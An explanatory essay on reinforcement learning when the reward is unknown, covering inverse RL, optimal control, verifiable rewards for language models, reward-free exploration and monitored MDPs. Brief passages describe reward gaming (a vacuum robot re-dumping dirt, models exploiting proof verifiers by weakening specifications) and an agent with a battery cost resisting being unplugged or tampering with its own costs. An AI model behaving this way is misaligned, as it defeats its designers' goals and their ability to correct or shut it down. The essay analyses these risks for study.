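# Reinforcement learning when the reward is unknown, and how learning it changes the control problem

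## Three ways a reward can be known or unknown

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how to choose actions one after another to collect as much reward as possible. A reward is a number that scores an action taken in a particular situation. Control theory, the engineering discipline behind autopilots and industrial regulators, treats nearly the same problem, except that engineers minimize a cost, such as fuel burned plus distance from a target. In both fields, someone usually specifies the reward or cost in advance.

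For many tasks, nobody can write down the reward. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, contrast chess, where a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, with getting a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of driving, where a driver constantly weighs several things against each other and would struggle to write down how much each one matters relative to the others. In such cases a machine has to infer the reward from what people do, choose or say.

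### Basic terms

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP, which has five parts. A state *s* describes the situation at one moment, such as a robot's position and speed. An action *a* is something the agent (the program or machine that makes the decisions) can do in that state. The dynamics p(s′ | s, a) give the probability of each next state s′ after action *a* in state *s*; "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action. The reward r(s, a) scores the action taken in that state. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards by multiplying a reward *t* steps ahead by γᵗ. Ye (2026), in *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning*, lists several reasons for discounting: the future is uncertain, money received early earns interest, and a γ below 1 keeps an endless sum of bounded rewards finite. An "MDP without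 reward" has the other four parts but no r.

A policy π gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action. The return of a single run is the discounted sum of its rewards, r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …. Runs vary by chance, so the value of a policy from a state, V^π(s), is the average return over all the runs that could follow. V\*(s) is the highest value that any policy achieves from s. Regret is the shortfall V\*(s) − V^π(s), always measured with the true reward, even when the agent was optimizing something else.

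Richard Bellman's equation ties these quantities together:

V\*(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) V\*(s′) ]

The best an agent can do from a state is to pick the action with the largest sum of immediate reward and discounted average value of the next state. With finitely many states and actions and γ below 1, exactly one function V\* satisfies the equation, and an agent acts optimally if in every state it takes an action that attains the maximum. The quantity in square brackets is called the action value Q(s, a), and it is the value of taking action *a* in state *s* and acting optimally afterwards.

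Both r and p have to come from outside the equation. An agent that lacks either one cannot simply solve it.

### The three situations

The running example is a courier robot that carries parcels between two buildings. It can take the path, which takes 5 minutes, or cross a lawn, which takes 2 minutes and damages the grass. The lawn's owners would consider that damage as bad as *w* minutes of delay, so crossing is equivalent to a trip of 2 + *w* minutes. A robot that knows *w* crosses the lawn when *w* is below 3.

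With a **known reward**, the robot has the whole formula, including *w*, and can compute the reward for any situation, including those it has only simulated. Board games are the clearest example. Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ positions, by Ye's figure, and a program that has the rules can score any finished game, even one nobody has played.

Or the robot may lack the formula but receive a number each time it acts. Suppose a groundskeeper inspects the grass after every crossing and enters the damage in minutes. The robot then has an **observed reward**, and it learns how much damage a crossing does by making one. Most of reinforcement learning starts from this set-up. Buffet, Pietquin and Weng (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning*, find it odd that the reward function is supposed to be unknown, yet the system's designer has to specify it. The reward function is unknown only to the agent, since a person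 or a program works out each number and passes it on.

In the third situation nobody reports a number, and the reward is a **hidden reward**. The robot might watch a human courier who has worked there for years and has a sense of what the owners dislike, or it might ask the owners which of two routes they would have preferred. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, describes the typical data as a log of states, actions and next states with no rewards. Such logs are common. A health economist who wants to know how physicians weigh risk against benefit has only their treatment decisions to go on. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The travellers supplied only their routes. The model had 360 million parameters, and the routes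 recommended with it were 16 to 24 percent better on the developers' measure of quality. A person or system whose behaviour serves as evidence in this way is called a demonstrator.

Whether a reward is observed or hidden can depend on what the designers want, even when the data is the same. A customer's star rating is an observed reward if the designers want only high ratings. If they want customers to be well served and treat the rating as a sign of that, the reward is hidden and the rating is evidence about it.

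### Unknown dynamics and wrong rewards

Not knowing the dynamics is different from not knowing the reward. The robot could know the exact value of *w* but not how its wheels grip wet grass, or it could have a perfect simulator of its wheels without knowing what the lawn is worth to anyone. Textbooks often treat the two as one problem. Ye, for example, calls algorithms "model-based" if they are for problems where both the reward function and the dynamics are available, and "model-free" if they are for problems where the agent has neither and must collect data on both.

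The two gaps close differently, though. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, consider an observer who watches a demonstrator for a very long time. The observer can estimate the dynamics by counting what share of the times the demonstrator took action *a* in state *s* led to s′. As the record grows, that share approaches the true probability, provided every pair of state and action keeps turning up. Counting also recovers the demonstrator's policy, but it cannot recover a hidden reward because the record does not include the reward.

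A reward is known if its formula is available, even if that formula is wrong. If the programmer counted travel time but forgot the lawn, the courier robot would have a known but incorrect reward. In a familiar textbook example, a vacuum robot earns a reward each time it cleans up dirt, so its best policy is to repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again. This policy has no regret under the robot's formula, but large regret by the standard of the people who bought it. Buffet and colleagues compare choosing a reward function to programming the desired behaviour, and a reward function can have bugs just as a program can. When the formula is wrong, the reward that people care about is in effect still hidden, and the agent is working with a stand-in.

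### Recht's remark

*A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (Recht, 2018), a survey written to bring control engineers and machine-learning researchers together, presents reinforcement learning as optimal control with unknown dynamics. Recht notes that some lines of work also treat the reward function R as unknown, but says that for his purposes "it makes no difference whether R is known or unknown."

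Recht's reason comes from the procedure he studies. A learner picks a policy and a number of steps, then runs the policy on a simulator or a physical machine. Each run returns the trajectory, which is the sequence of states and actions, and the reward at each step. The learner uses all the data collected so far to pick the next policy, aiming for a high reward in few runs. A learner that knows the reward formula can compute the rewards from the trajectory, while one that doesn't can observe the same rewards directly. The formula adds information only about situations that no run has visited. When the dynamics are unknown, neither learner can plan reliably for those situations, so Recht's remark is a reasonable simplification for known and observed rewards.

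It does not carry over to hidden rewards, because a run then returns a trajectory without rewards, and the learner has no basis for ranking policies. Having to get the reward from somewhere else might add only one step, in which the agent estimates the reward before carrying on as usual. Or the estimate might introduce errors and incentives that the usual methods were not built to handle.

### Noisily rational choice

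To infer a hidden reward from behaviour, an agent needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how the demonstrator's reward relates to their actions. The simplest assumption is that the demonstrator always takes the best action, but records of real behaviour soon contradict it. Under this assumption, a courier who takes the path on Monday and the lawn on Tuesday, in identical conditions, would have to be exactly indifferent between them.

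Most work therefore uses a softer assumption. A noisily rational demonstrator chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value times a constant β:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σₐ′ exp(β Q(s, a′))

The constant β sets how strongly the demonstrator's choices depend on the values of the actions. At β = 0 the demonstrator picks at random, and as β grows the best action takes nearly all the probability. If there are two options and one is worth one unit more, the better one is chosen 73 percent of the time at β = 1 and 95 percent at β = 3. No action ever has probability zero, so one strange choice does not invalidate the inference. The probabilities depend only on differences in value, so adding the same amount to every option does not change them. Doubling all the values has the same effect as doubling β, so the size of an estimated reward is hard to interpret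 unless β is fixed.

The formula, also called softmax, Boltzmann or multinomial logit, has at least two justifications. Economists derive it from random utility. They assume that each option has a value plus a private shock, which is a reason for or against the option that the demonstrator can see and the observer cannot. The demonstrator picks the option with the largest total. If the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve used to model extreme values, then the probability of choosing a particular option is exactly the expression above, and less variable shocks mean a higher β. Machine-learning researchers more often derive the same expression from an agent that maximises its return plus a bonus for the randomness of its choices, measured by entropy.

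Kang proves that, once the scales of the shock and the bonus match, the two models predict the same behaviour in every state, so they can't be distinguished using a log of states and actions. In the economists' version, the demonstrator makes no mistakes, and an odd choice had a good reason that the observer missed, while other users of the formula treat the same choice as a mistake.

When choices unfold over time, a demonstrator whose later choices will also be noisy should not value the future as if those choices would all be optimal. Kang and Cao and colleagues replace the maximum in Bellman's equation with a smoothed maximum, (1/β) log Σₐ exp(β Q(s, a)). With *n* actions, it exceeds the true maximum by at most (log *n*)/β, so the two nearly agree when β is large.

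### Where the problem came from

Rudolf Kalman raised the question in control theory in 1964, when he asked which costs would make a given control rule optimal. Economists took it up in the 1970s. Cao and colleagues trace that line through Keeney and Raiffa's work on utility functions (1976) and Sargent's study of how firms' demand for labour changes over time (1978). It grew into structural estimation, in which economists estimate the preferences behind people's choices, not just the patterns in those choices.

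Researchers make the extra effort to predict behaviour under conditions that nobody has yet observed. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax had hardly varied, so past behaviour alone could not show what a lower one would do. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated what Danish car owners want from a car, then computed how they would buy and trade cars under other tax rates. They found that combining a lower tax on new cars with a higher tax on fuel could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

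Machine learning researchers took up the problem later and mostly independently. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, presented it to a conference on learning theory, partly because people and animals have no reward function that anyone can look up. Two years later Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the first algorithms under that name and found that many different rewards fit the same behaviour. Economists and computer scientists use much the same equations for different purposes. Economists use the estimated reward to predict what people will do, while engineers give it to a machine to maximise, so any error in the estimate becomes an error in the machine's objective.

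## What a controller can do with a known cost formula

Suppose the courier robot has its whole cost formula, which assigns 5 minutes to the path and 2 + *w* minutes to the lawn. When *w* is 2, the robot crosses the lawn. If the owners reseed the grass and raise *w* to 6, the robot takes the path on its next trip, without first having to cross the lawn to learn the new cost. It can calculate the cost of a trip without taking it, so it can re-plan as soon as the goal changes.

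With a formula, a controller can also compute the gradient of the cost, the rate at which the cost changes as each action changes, and use it to improve a plan. An engineer can also prove properties of the controller before switching it on. All four abilities also depend on a model of the dynamics, because a cost formula scores a situation but does not predict which situation an action will lead to.

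### The linear-quadratic regulator

The simplest useful example is a cart on a rail, at distance *x* from a mark. The controller pushes it by an amount *u*, and its next position is x + u. Each step costs q x² + r u², where *q* weights the distance from the mark and *r* weights the push. Here both equal 1. The controller should minimise the total undiscounted cost over all future steps. Engineers call this problem the linear-quadratic regulator, or LQR, because the dynamics are linear and the cost is quadratic.

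With costs in place of rewards, the maximum in Bellman's equation becomes a minimum. Guess that the lowest achievable total cost from position *x* is P x², for some number P. Then

P x² = minᵤ [ x² + u² + P (x + u)² ]

Setting the derivative of the bracket to zero gives 2u + 2P(x + u) = 0, so the best push is u = −P x / (1 + P). Putting that back into the equation and dividing by x² leaves P = 1 + P / (1 + P), which simplifies to P² − P − 1 = 0. This is the Riccati equation for the cart. Its roots are 1.618 and −0.618, and since the total cost cannot be negative, P = 1.618. The rule is therefore u = −0.618x.

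We can calculate the cart's positions and the total cost without moving a cart. From x = 10, the rule moves the cart to 3.82, then 1.46, then 0.56, at a total cost of 161.8. The total would be 200 if the cart moved to the mark in one step, and 166.7 if it halved the distance at every step.

If the weights in the cost formula change, the controller can re-plan with one line of algebra. For weights q on position and r on pushing, the equation is P² − qP − qr = 0 and the rule is u = −P x / (r + P). If the weight on pushing becomes four times as large, P rises to 2.56 and the rule weakens to u = −0.39x. If the mark moves to position 5, the controller uses x − 5 in place of *x*.

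The proofs are also short. Under the original rule, the next position is always 0.382x, so the cart gets 62 percent closer to the mark at each step, from any starting point. If the motor is stronger or weaker than the engineer believed, so that the next position is really x + bu, the cart moves to (1 − 0.618b)x. This is still closer to the mark for any *b* between 0 and about 3.2, so the engineer knows in advance how wrong the motor's specification can be before the cart runs away.

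Real machines have many state variables, so *q*, *r* and P become matrices, but standard linear algebra still solves the equation. Random disturbances do not change the rule, because, as Recht notes, they add a fixed amount to the cost whatever the controller does. He also observes that engineers usually cannot choose the dynamics but can choose the cost, so they may as well choose one that makes the problem easy to solve. Choosing it well "tends to be an art form". Different costs can also produce the same controller. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Convex Optimization Approach to Model-Free Inverse Optimal Control with Provable Convergence* that multiplying *q* and *r* by the same number leaves the rule unchanged, so watching the cart cannot reveal the scale of its costs.

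### Model-predictive control

The Riccati solution is no longer exact when the motor has a maximum force. Model-predictive control handles such cases by simulating many sequences of actions a few steps ahead, picking the sequence with the lowest total cost, and carrying out only its first action. The controller then measures where the machine ended up and plans again from there.

Planning a few steps ahead is often enough. If the cart's controller plans a single push and scores the resulting position at x², it chooses u = −0.5x. Planning two pushes gives −0.6x, and planning three gives −0.615x, which is very close to −0.618x, the optimal choice over an infinite horizon.

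The repeated measurement corrects many errors in the model, and engineers can write hard limits on forces or positions directly into the search. With a longer horizon, the plan depends less on a good estimate of the costs beyond the horizon and more on accurate dynamics. Recht describes a radio-controlled racing car that combined planning with learning. The controller scored the final state of each plan by the cost it had recorded the last time the car was in that state, and gave an infinite cost to states the car had never visited. Each plan therefore had to end somewhere the car had already reached safely. After a few laps, the car outperformed a human operator.

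### Gradients from the formula and gradients from samples

A controller can improve a plan of many pushes by calculating how each push affects the total cost. A push on the cart shifts every later position by the same amount, so the derivative of the total cost with respect to the push at step *t* is 2r uₜ plus 2q times the sum of all the later positions. The controller can simulate the plan once to get the positions, then compute all the derivatives in one backward pass. Automatic differentiation software does the same for neural networks with millions of parameters, usually with a few times the computation needed to calculate the cost once.

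A controller that only observes costs has to experiment. It can nudge one number at a time and run the machine again after each nudge, which takes d + 1 runs if there are *d* numbers to tune. Or it can nudge them all at once in a random direction ε and compare the costs J on either side:

g = ε · [ J(θ + σε) − J(θ − σε) ] / (2σ)

Here θ is the list of numbers and σ is the size of the nudge. If ε comes from a standard normal distribution and σ is small, *g* equals the true gradient on average. But a single estimate is mostly noise, with an expected squared error d + 1 times the squared length of the gradient. Reducing that error to a tenth of the squared length requires averaging over about 10(d + 1) directions, with two runs for each.

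| Numbers to tune | Through the formula | One nudge at a time | Random directions, squared error of a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | one pass forwards, one back | 11 runs | 220 runs |
| 1,000 | one pass forwards, one back | 1,001 runs | about 20,000 runs |
| 1,000,000 | one pass forwards, one back | 1,000,001 runs | about 20 million runs |

In practice, learners take many small, noisy steps instead of waiting for such an accurate estimate, but the number of steps still tends to grow with *d*.

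Reinforcement learning often randomises the actions rather than the policy's parameters. After each run, a policy-gradient method multiplies the return by the gradient of the log-probability of the actions taken, and moves the policy's parameters in that direction. Actions that came before a high return become more likely. The method needs no formula for the reward and no model of the dynamics, but it can be very inefficient. Recht gives the example of subtracting a million from rewards that lie between 0 and 1. The ranking of the policies does not change, but learning takes about a million times longer because the offset is so much larger than the differences between rewards. Differentiating a known cost formula removes such a constant automatically, whereas policy-gradient methods usually have to subtract an average of past rewards, called a baseline.

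In 2018 Recht compared several methods on small regulator problems with unknown dynamics. One task was to steer an object to a target in runs of ten steps, given its position and velocity. A single run was enough to estimate the dynamics to three digits, and solving the Riccati equation with that estimate gave a nearly optimal controller. A method that estimated action values from data also did well with ten observations. Policy gradient needed thousands of times as many samples, even though it had only two numbers to tune. Recht had also given it a baseline and an improved step-size rule.

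In a test on a simulated data centre, the proofs were reliable only to the extent that the model was accurate. The centre had three heat sources that grew steadily hotter unless cooled. The fitted model sometimes showed a source as cooling by itself, and controllers computed from fitted models often failed to keep the simulated temperatures stable. Recht got much more reliable controllers by estimating the model's error and optimising for the worst case within it. Methods without a model still performed far worse after 5,000 iterations.

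These tasks favor model-fitting because the true dynamics were exactly of the kind the model assumed. Recht and two colleagues found that plain random search over linear controllers matched the best results of the time on simulated walking robots, whose dynamics change abruptly whenever a foot touches the ground. However, learning was slow in nearly a quarter of the runs on a humanoid. The comparison that model-fitting won also doesn't isolate the value of the cost formula, because the winning method both had the formula and estimated the dynamics.

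### Rewards that are programs

The most prominent known rewards today are programs that check the work of language models. For a mathematics problem, the program returns 1 if the model's final answer matches the correct one and 0 otherwise. Researchers call training with such rewards reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists other sources of these rewards: tests for code, proof checkers for logic, database lookups for factual questions, and wins or losses for games.

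Training this way can work very well. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model only for correct final answers and for following a set format. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

The checker is a fully known reward, because the trainer can run it on any answer, but it has no useful gradient. Changing one character of a wrong answer almost always leaves the reward at 0 and only occasionally changes it to 1. Guo and colleagues therefore used a sampling method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, in which the model writes several answers to the same question. Training uses the group's average reward as the baseline and makes the above-average answers more likely. Sampling is more practical here than the table above might suggest, partly because the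 model can already solve some of the problems when training starts. Automatic differentiation also still gives the exact gradient of the log-probability of an answer, so only the effect of the answer on the reward has to be estimated from samples.

Training stalls when all of a model's attempts fail. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a model wrote eight attempts at each programming task. If all eight fail, their scores all equal the average, and the model learns nothing from them. A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts will get eight failures 92 percent of the time. Writing and checking the attempts also took so much computing power that the experimenters, who had about eight graphics processors, could not train a model much larger than 7 billion parameters.

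Giving partial credit helps a model learn. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write programs together with proofs that the programs meet a formal specification. A verifier splits each task into proof obligations, such as showing that a program never reads past the end of a list. They scored each attempt by the weighted fraction of obligations it met, with a large bonus for a complete proof. This score separates a near miss from a program that does not compile, although it does not provide a derivative. The success rate on held-out tasks from the benchmark DafnyBench rose from 66.1 to 93.5 percent, compared with 71.0 percent under a pass-or-fail reward with otherwise identical settings.

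A controller that knows the cost formula can score imagined actions without a gradient. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs in the formal language Lean. Its state is what remains to be proved, its action is a proof step, and every step earns a reward of −1, which favours short proofs. Lean computes the exact result of each step, so the dynamics are known too, and AlphaProof can search a large tree of possible steps. A neural network guides the search by suggesting steps and estimating how much work remains. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems.

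AlphaProof has only part of the cart controller's ability to re-plan. Lean can immediately check attempts to prove a new theorem, but finding a proof may take a lot of searching, whereas the cart's controller only had to solve a quadratic equation. Extending the search from 2 minutes to 12 hours on one of Google's AI chips raised the success rate by more than 10 percentage points on two hard benchmarks. Training the network further on variants of the problem at hand added another 15 points, but took up to hundreds of chip-days per problem.

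Proof is also still possible, but only for single outputs. If Lean accepts a proof, the theorem holds, and if a verifier accepts a program, the program meets its specification on every input. Ordinary tests are weaker because they cover only the inputs tested. None of these checks shows that the model will solve the next problem, whereas the proof for the cart covers every starting position.

A reward can be known exactly and still leave out something people want. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives the reward from one reproduction of DeepSeek's training. The model gets 1 point for the right format and −1 for the wrong one, plus 2 points for a correct answer, −1.5 for an incorrect one and −2 for a missing one, but nothing for clear writing. Guo and colleagues trained a model on correctness and format alone, and it mixed English and Chinese within its reasoning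 and was often hard to read. It scored 24.7 on AlpacaEval, which tests how well a model meets people's general requests. Its successor, DeepSeek-R1, which they trained separately in several stages, scored 87.6. One of those stages used a reward model to bring its answers closer to human preferences. Specifications can be incomplete too, and a model can exploit a verifier by weakening the specification or assuming what it was supposed to prove. Ma and colleagues added a separate check for both and scored such attempts below a genuine partial proof.

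### LeCun's proposal

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and former chief AI scientist at Meta, wants to build general-purpose agents that, like the regulator, have known costs with gradients. A perception module estimates the state of the world, and a learned world model predicts the results of imagined actions. The agent then searches for the actions that minimise a task cost plus a set of guardrail costs that it cannot change. In *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) calls this procedure "identical to Model Predictive Control" and recommends it over reinforcement learning. He would use reinforcement learning only to adjust the world model or the cost predictions when a plan fails.

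LeCun (2022) divides the cost into a fixed part and a trainable critic that predicts the fixed part's future values. Every module is differentiable (Meta AI, *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*), so gradients can run from the cost back through the predictions to the actions. LeCun argues that guardrails can make such agents "safe by construction". He has compared making them safe to making aircraft safe through careful engineering and regulation, according to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*.

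However, the guarantee covers only what the costs measure, and someone still has to write them. Crest Africa reported that LeCun has suggested "don't run people over" as one guardrail. A penalty on predicted collisions could express that, provided the perception module recognises people. LeCun also listed empathy, for which nobody has a formula. Developers could have people label videos for signs of joy and pain, train a network on the labels and install it as a fixed cost. The resulting formula would be an estimate of a hidden reward, and keeping it fixed would preserve its errors. A planner searches for whatever makes the computed cost lowest, including situations unlike any in the labelled videos, where the network may be badly wrong. The critic has a similar weakness because it has to predict the cost of untried plans. Even simple costs can have side effects. For example, a built-in cost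 for a low battery gives an agent a reason to stop people from unplugging it.

LeCun proposes to solve the wider problem of giving machines the right objectives by trial and error in isolated test environments. He adds that societies already design objectives for powerful entities when they make laws. But a planner minimises the cost as written, whereas courts can interpret a badly worded law according to its purpose. LeCun's 2024 slides also list learning the cost modules by inverse reinforcement learning as an unsolved problem. The disagreement is therefore more about how hard it will be to learn some costs, and whether this can wait until the rest of the agent works, than about whether they must be learned.

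*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to the objection, proposes a trainable "Altruism Controller" that would correct the system after it produced antisocial plans. It acknowledges that this controller could also fail, and that a robot able to tamper with itself could alter even the fixed costs.

In a conversation with LeCun, James Manyika of Google asked how an agent could search for solutions in science when nobody knows the objective function (LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*). LeCun replied that the agent should estimate how reliable its predictions are, try actions whose results it is unsure of, and correct its model when it turns out to be wrong. An agent can learn dynamics this way because it sees what happens after it acts, but it can learn a cost this way only if it also observes the actual cost of its action.

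## Learning a reward that is seen only after acting

Suppose the courier robot does not know *w*, but the groundskeeper reports the damage after every crossing. The robot believes *w* is equally likely to be 1 or 9. Crossing the lawn would carry a penalty equivalent to either 3 or 11 minutes, an average of 7, while the penalty for the path is always 5. For a single trip, the robot should take the path.

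Over many trips, crossing the lawn once can be worth the risk because it reveals *w*. The robot then crosses on every later trip if *w* is 1, taking 3 minutes each time, and goes back to the path if *w* is 9, taking 5. Later trips therefore average 4 minutes. Over *n* trips, trying the lawn first takes 7 + 4(n − 1) minutes on average and keeping to the path takes 5n, so trying the lawn saves time on average if there are more than three trips. Over 100 trips it saves an average of 97 minutes.

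A robot that knew *w* from the start would average 4 minutes per trip, so a robot that has to discover *w* loses 3 minutes in total, however many trips follow. If nobody reports the damage, the robot learns nothing by crossing. It should then take the path every time, and it loses an average of one minute per trip for as long as it works.

### One average or a whole distribution

Theorists often assume that an unknown reward adds little difficulty if the learner can observe it. A learner that does not know the dynamics has to try every relevant action many times anyway, and it sees the rewards as it does so. For this reason, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) write in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* that learning the reward is "typically not the statistical barrier" to efficient learning.

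For one state and action, the expected reward is a single number. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, 185 samples are enough to estimate it to within 0.1 with 95 percent confidence. The dynamics for the same state and action are a list of probabilities, one for each possible next state. With 100 possible next states, about 3,600 samples are enough, by a standard bound, to estimate the average of any function with values between 0 and 1 to within 0.1. A learner with enough data to estimate the whole list this accurately therefore has about twenty times what it needs for the reward. In general, the number of samples needed grows as 1/ε² for the reward and as S/ε² for the list, where ε is the permitted error and S is the number of states.

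This comparison assumes that rewards stay within a modest range. If one crossing in a thousand cuts a buried cable and causes a 10,000-minute delay, this risk adds an average of 10 minutes per crossing, but the robot may cross hundreds of times before it first cuts a cable.

A learner that knows its reward also doesn't need the whole list of next-state probabilities. Bellman's equation uses the dynamics only to average V\* over the next states, and that average is a single number. With S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, the best algorithms for one specified reward therefore need about SAH²/ε² episodes, which includes only one factor of S. Learning enough to handle any reward specified later requires a second factor of S.

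### Exploring before the reward is known

Engineers often revise a reward several times before a machine behaves as they want, and collecting new data after each revision is wasteful. Jin and colleagues therefore split learning into two phases. In the exploration phase, the learner acts without any reward and records what happens. In the planning phase, someone supplies a reward, and the learner has to find a good policy from its records alone.

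The learner starts exploring with made-up rewards. For each state and each step of the episode, it sets a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 for everything else. To maximize this reward, it uses an existing reinforcement learning algorithm, EULER, to learn policies that reach the state at that step as reliably as possible. Once there, the learner acts at random so that it tries every action. Finally, it runs policies drawn at random from all those learned for the different states and steps, and stores the results.

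Some states are almost unreachable under any policy. The algorithm can ignore them because they contribute almost nothing to any policy's value. The stored runs include each action in every other state at least 1/(2SAH) times as often as the policy that takes it there most often does.

Planning is simpler, because the learner only has to estimate the dynamics by counting transitions and then solve Bellman's equation for the supplied reward as if the estimates were exact. With enough data, the estimated value of every policy is within ε of its true value for every possible reward at once. An engineer can therefore try any number of rewards without collecting more data.

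The algorithm needs about H⁵S²A/ε² episodes, leaving out logarithms and smaller terms. Jin and colleagues also prove that any method with the same guarantee needs at least about S²AH²/ε². Compared with the SAH²/ε² for a reward specified in advance, exploring without knowing the reward takes about S times as many episodes in the worst case, or about 1,000 times as many for a problem with 1,000 states.

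Their proof uses a state from which each action leads to one of many end states, with nearly equal probabilities. The reward chosen afterwards can make any group of end states valuable, so the learner has to know the small differences between all the probabilities. One such state gives one factor of S, and placing many of them in the same problem gives the second.

Later algorithms use less data. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) presents a simpler method that directly reduces the error in the action values of every policy under every reward, and it needs fewer episodes when episodes are long. The extra factor of S remains because the learner must cover every possible reward. If the learner has to handle only N rewards, a result described in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) replaces that factor with log N, which is about 14 for a million rewards.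 Jin and colleagues had left open whether exploration needs fewer episodes when there is one fixed reward that the learner cannot yet see, and this result suggests that it does.

The amount of extra data needed when the reward isn't known in advance also depends on the structure of the problem. In a linear MDP, the rewards and dynamics are linear functions of known features of the state and action, so experience in one state provides information about others. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) finds no comparable gap in linear MDPs. In the worst case, a learner that knows the reward in advance needs about as much data as one that does not.

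All of these methods need someone to supply the reward before planning. They let a learner study the dynamics beforehand, but they do not help it find out what people want.

### Paying to see the reward

An agent may also get to choose whether to see its reward. For example, the reward for a treatment in a clinical trial is the patient's outcome, which may require an expensive test to measure. In *Active Reinforcement Learning*, Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) study agents that choose an action at each step and decide whether to see the resulting reward at a fixed cost *c*. The reward counts towards the agent's total whether or not the agent sees it.

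If the groundskeeper's inspection adds *c* minutes for the courier robot, trying the lawn first gives an average total of 7 + *c* + 4(*n* − 1) minutes over *n* trips. This is less than the total for the path if there are more than 3 + *c* trips. Crossing once without an inspection would be pointless, because the robot would risk the damage and learn nothing.

The simplest general case is a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among a few options with unknown average rewards. When the agent always sees its reward, the best achievable worst-case regret over *n* rounds grows as n^(1/2). When observing a reward incurs a penalty, it grows as n^(2/3). Ignoring constants, regret over a million rounds would be 1,000 in the first case and 10,000 in the second.

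The difference in loss comes from options that are nearly equal. If two average rewards differ by Δ, telling them apart takes about 1/Δ² observations. In an ordinary bandit, trying the worse option loses only Δ each time, so the comparison loses about 1/Δ in total. If the agent instead loses a fixed amount *c* per observation, the total is about c/Δ². The agent could skip the comparison and guess, but it would risk losing Δ in every round, or nΔ over n rounds. The worst case is the Δ at which guessing and comparing lose about the same amount. In the ordinary bandit, this Δ is about n^(−1/2), and the loss is about n^(1/2). When each observation loses *c*, it is about (c/n)^(1/3), and the loss is about c^(1/3) n^(2/3).

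The best strategy is to look in every round up to some point and then never look again. After a round without looking, the agent has the same information and less time to use it, so looking cannot become worthwhile later.

Standard exploration methods do not determine when an agent should stop observing rewards. An optimistic agent acts as if each uncertain option were as good as it could plausibly be. Thompson sampling draws one plausible set of rewards at random and takes the best action for it. But under any set of rewards, taking an action and observing its reward is worse by *c* than taking the same action without observing, so neither method gives the agent a reason to observe. An agent that calculates the value of just one more observation stops too early, because a single observation rarely changes which option seems best.

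Krueger and colleagues propose estimating how many looks in a row it would take to change which action the agent prefers. The agent looks if the total cost of those looks is less than a set multiple of the regret it expects from committing now. In simulations with 10,000 rounds and a cost of 2 or 50 per look, this rule never quite beat the best alternative, but it was more reliable across different costs.

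In a full MDP, some rewards are not worth observing even if the agent knows nothing about them. Every game of chess visits the starting position once, so a reward for that position cannot affect which move is best. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a long corridor that forks at the end, where only the two final states are worth checking. Algorithms that estimated the value of learning each reward separately did best there. On a ten-state chain with a reward only at the end, the same algorithms observed rewards too often and did worse than a method that used simulations to decide how often to observe them. The experiments were small, and the agents already knew the dynamics.

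If the dynamics are unknown, the agent can learn them without making queries, since it always sees where its actions lead. It may therefore be best to learn the dynamics first and then decide which rewards are worth querying. Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, relate the problem to planning in which the agent's beliefs are part of the state, so a plan can account for how a query would change later decisions. In one of their examples, the agent chooses between paths at the start, and it should query the rewards everywhere because they all bear on that choice.

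### Monitored MDPs

Sometimes an agent can see its reward only under certain conditions, such as when a human supervisor is present or when the agent is in the one room a sensor covers. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) models this by adding a second process, the monitor, with its own states, actions and rewards. At each step the agent receives through the monitor either the true reward from the environment or a blank. The agent should maximise the sum of the environment's rewards and the monitor's, including rewards it never sees. Active reinforcement learning is the special case in which the agent can see any reward by accepting a penalty.

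*Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes an agent in a corridor with a small coin at the left end and a large coin at the far right. The agent starts near the small coin. It can push a button to switch on a monitor that shows the value of the coins, but pushing the button reduces the agent's reward. The coins are worth the same whether the monitor is on or off. If the agent does not discount the future too heavily, its best policy is to walk to the large coin without pushing the button, but it has to push the button first to discover this policy.

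An optimistic agent never does. It starts with the same high estimate for both coins and goes to the left one because it is closer. With the monitor off, it sees no reward that could correct its estimate, so it makes the same choice next time. Filling in the missing rewards with learned estimates does not help unless the agent sometimes sees real rewards.

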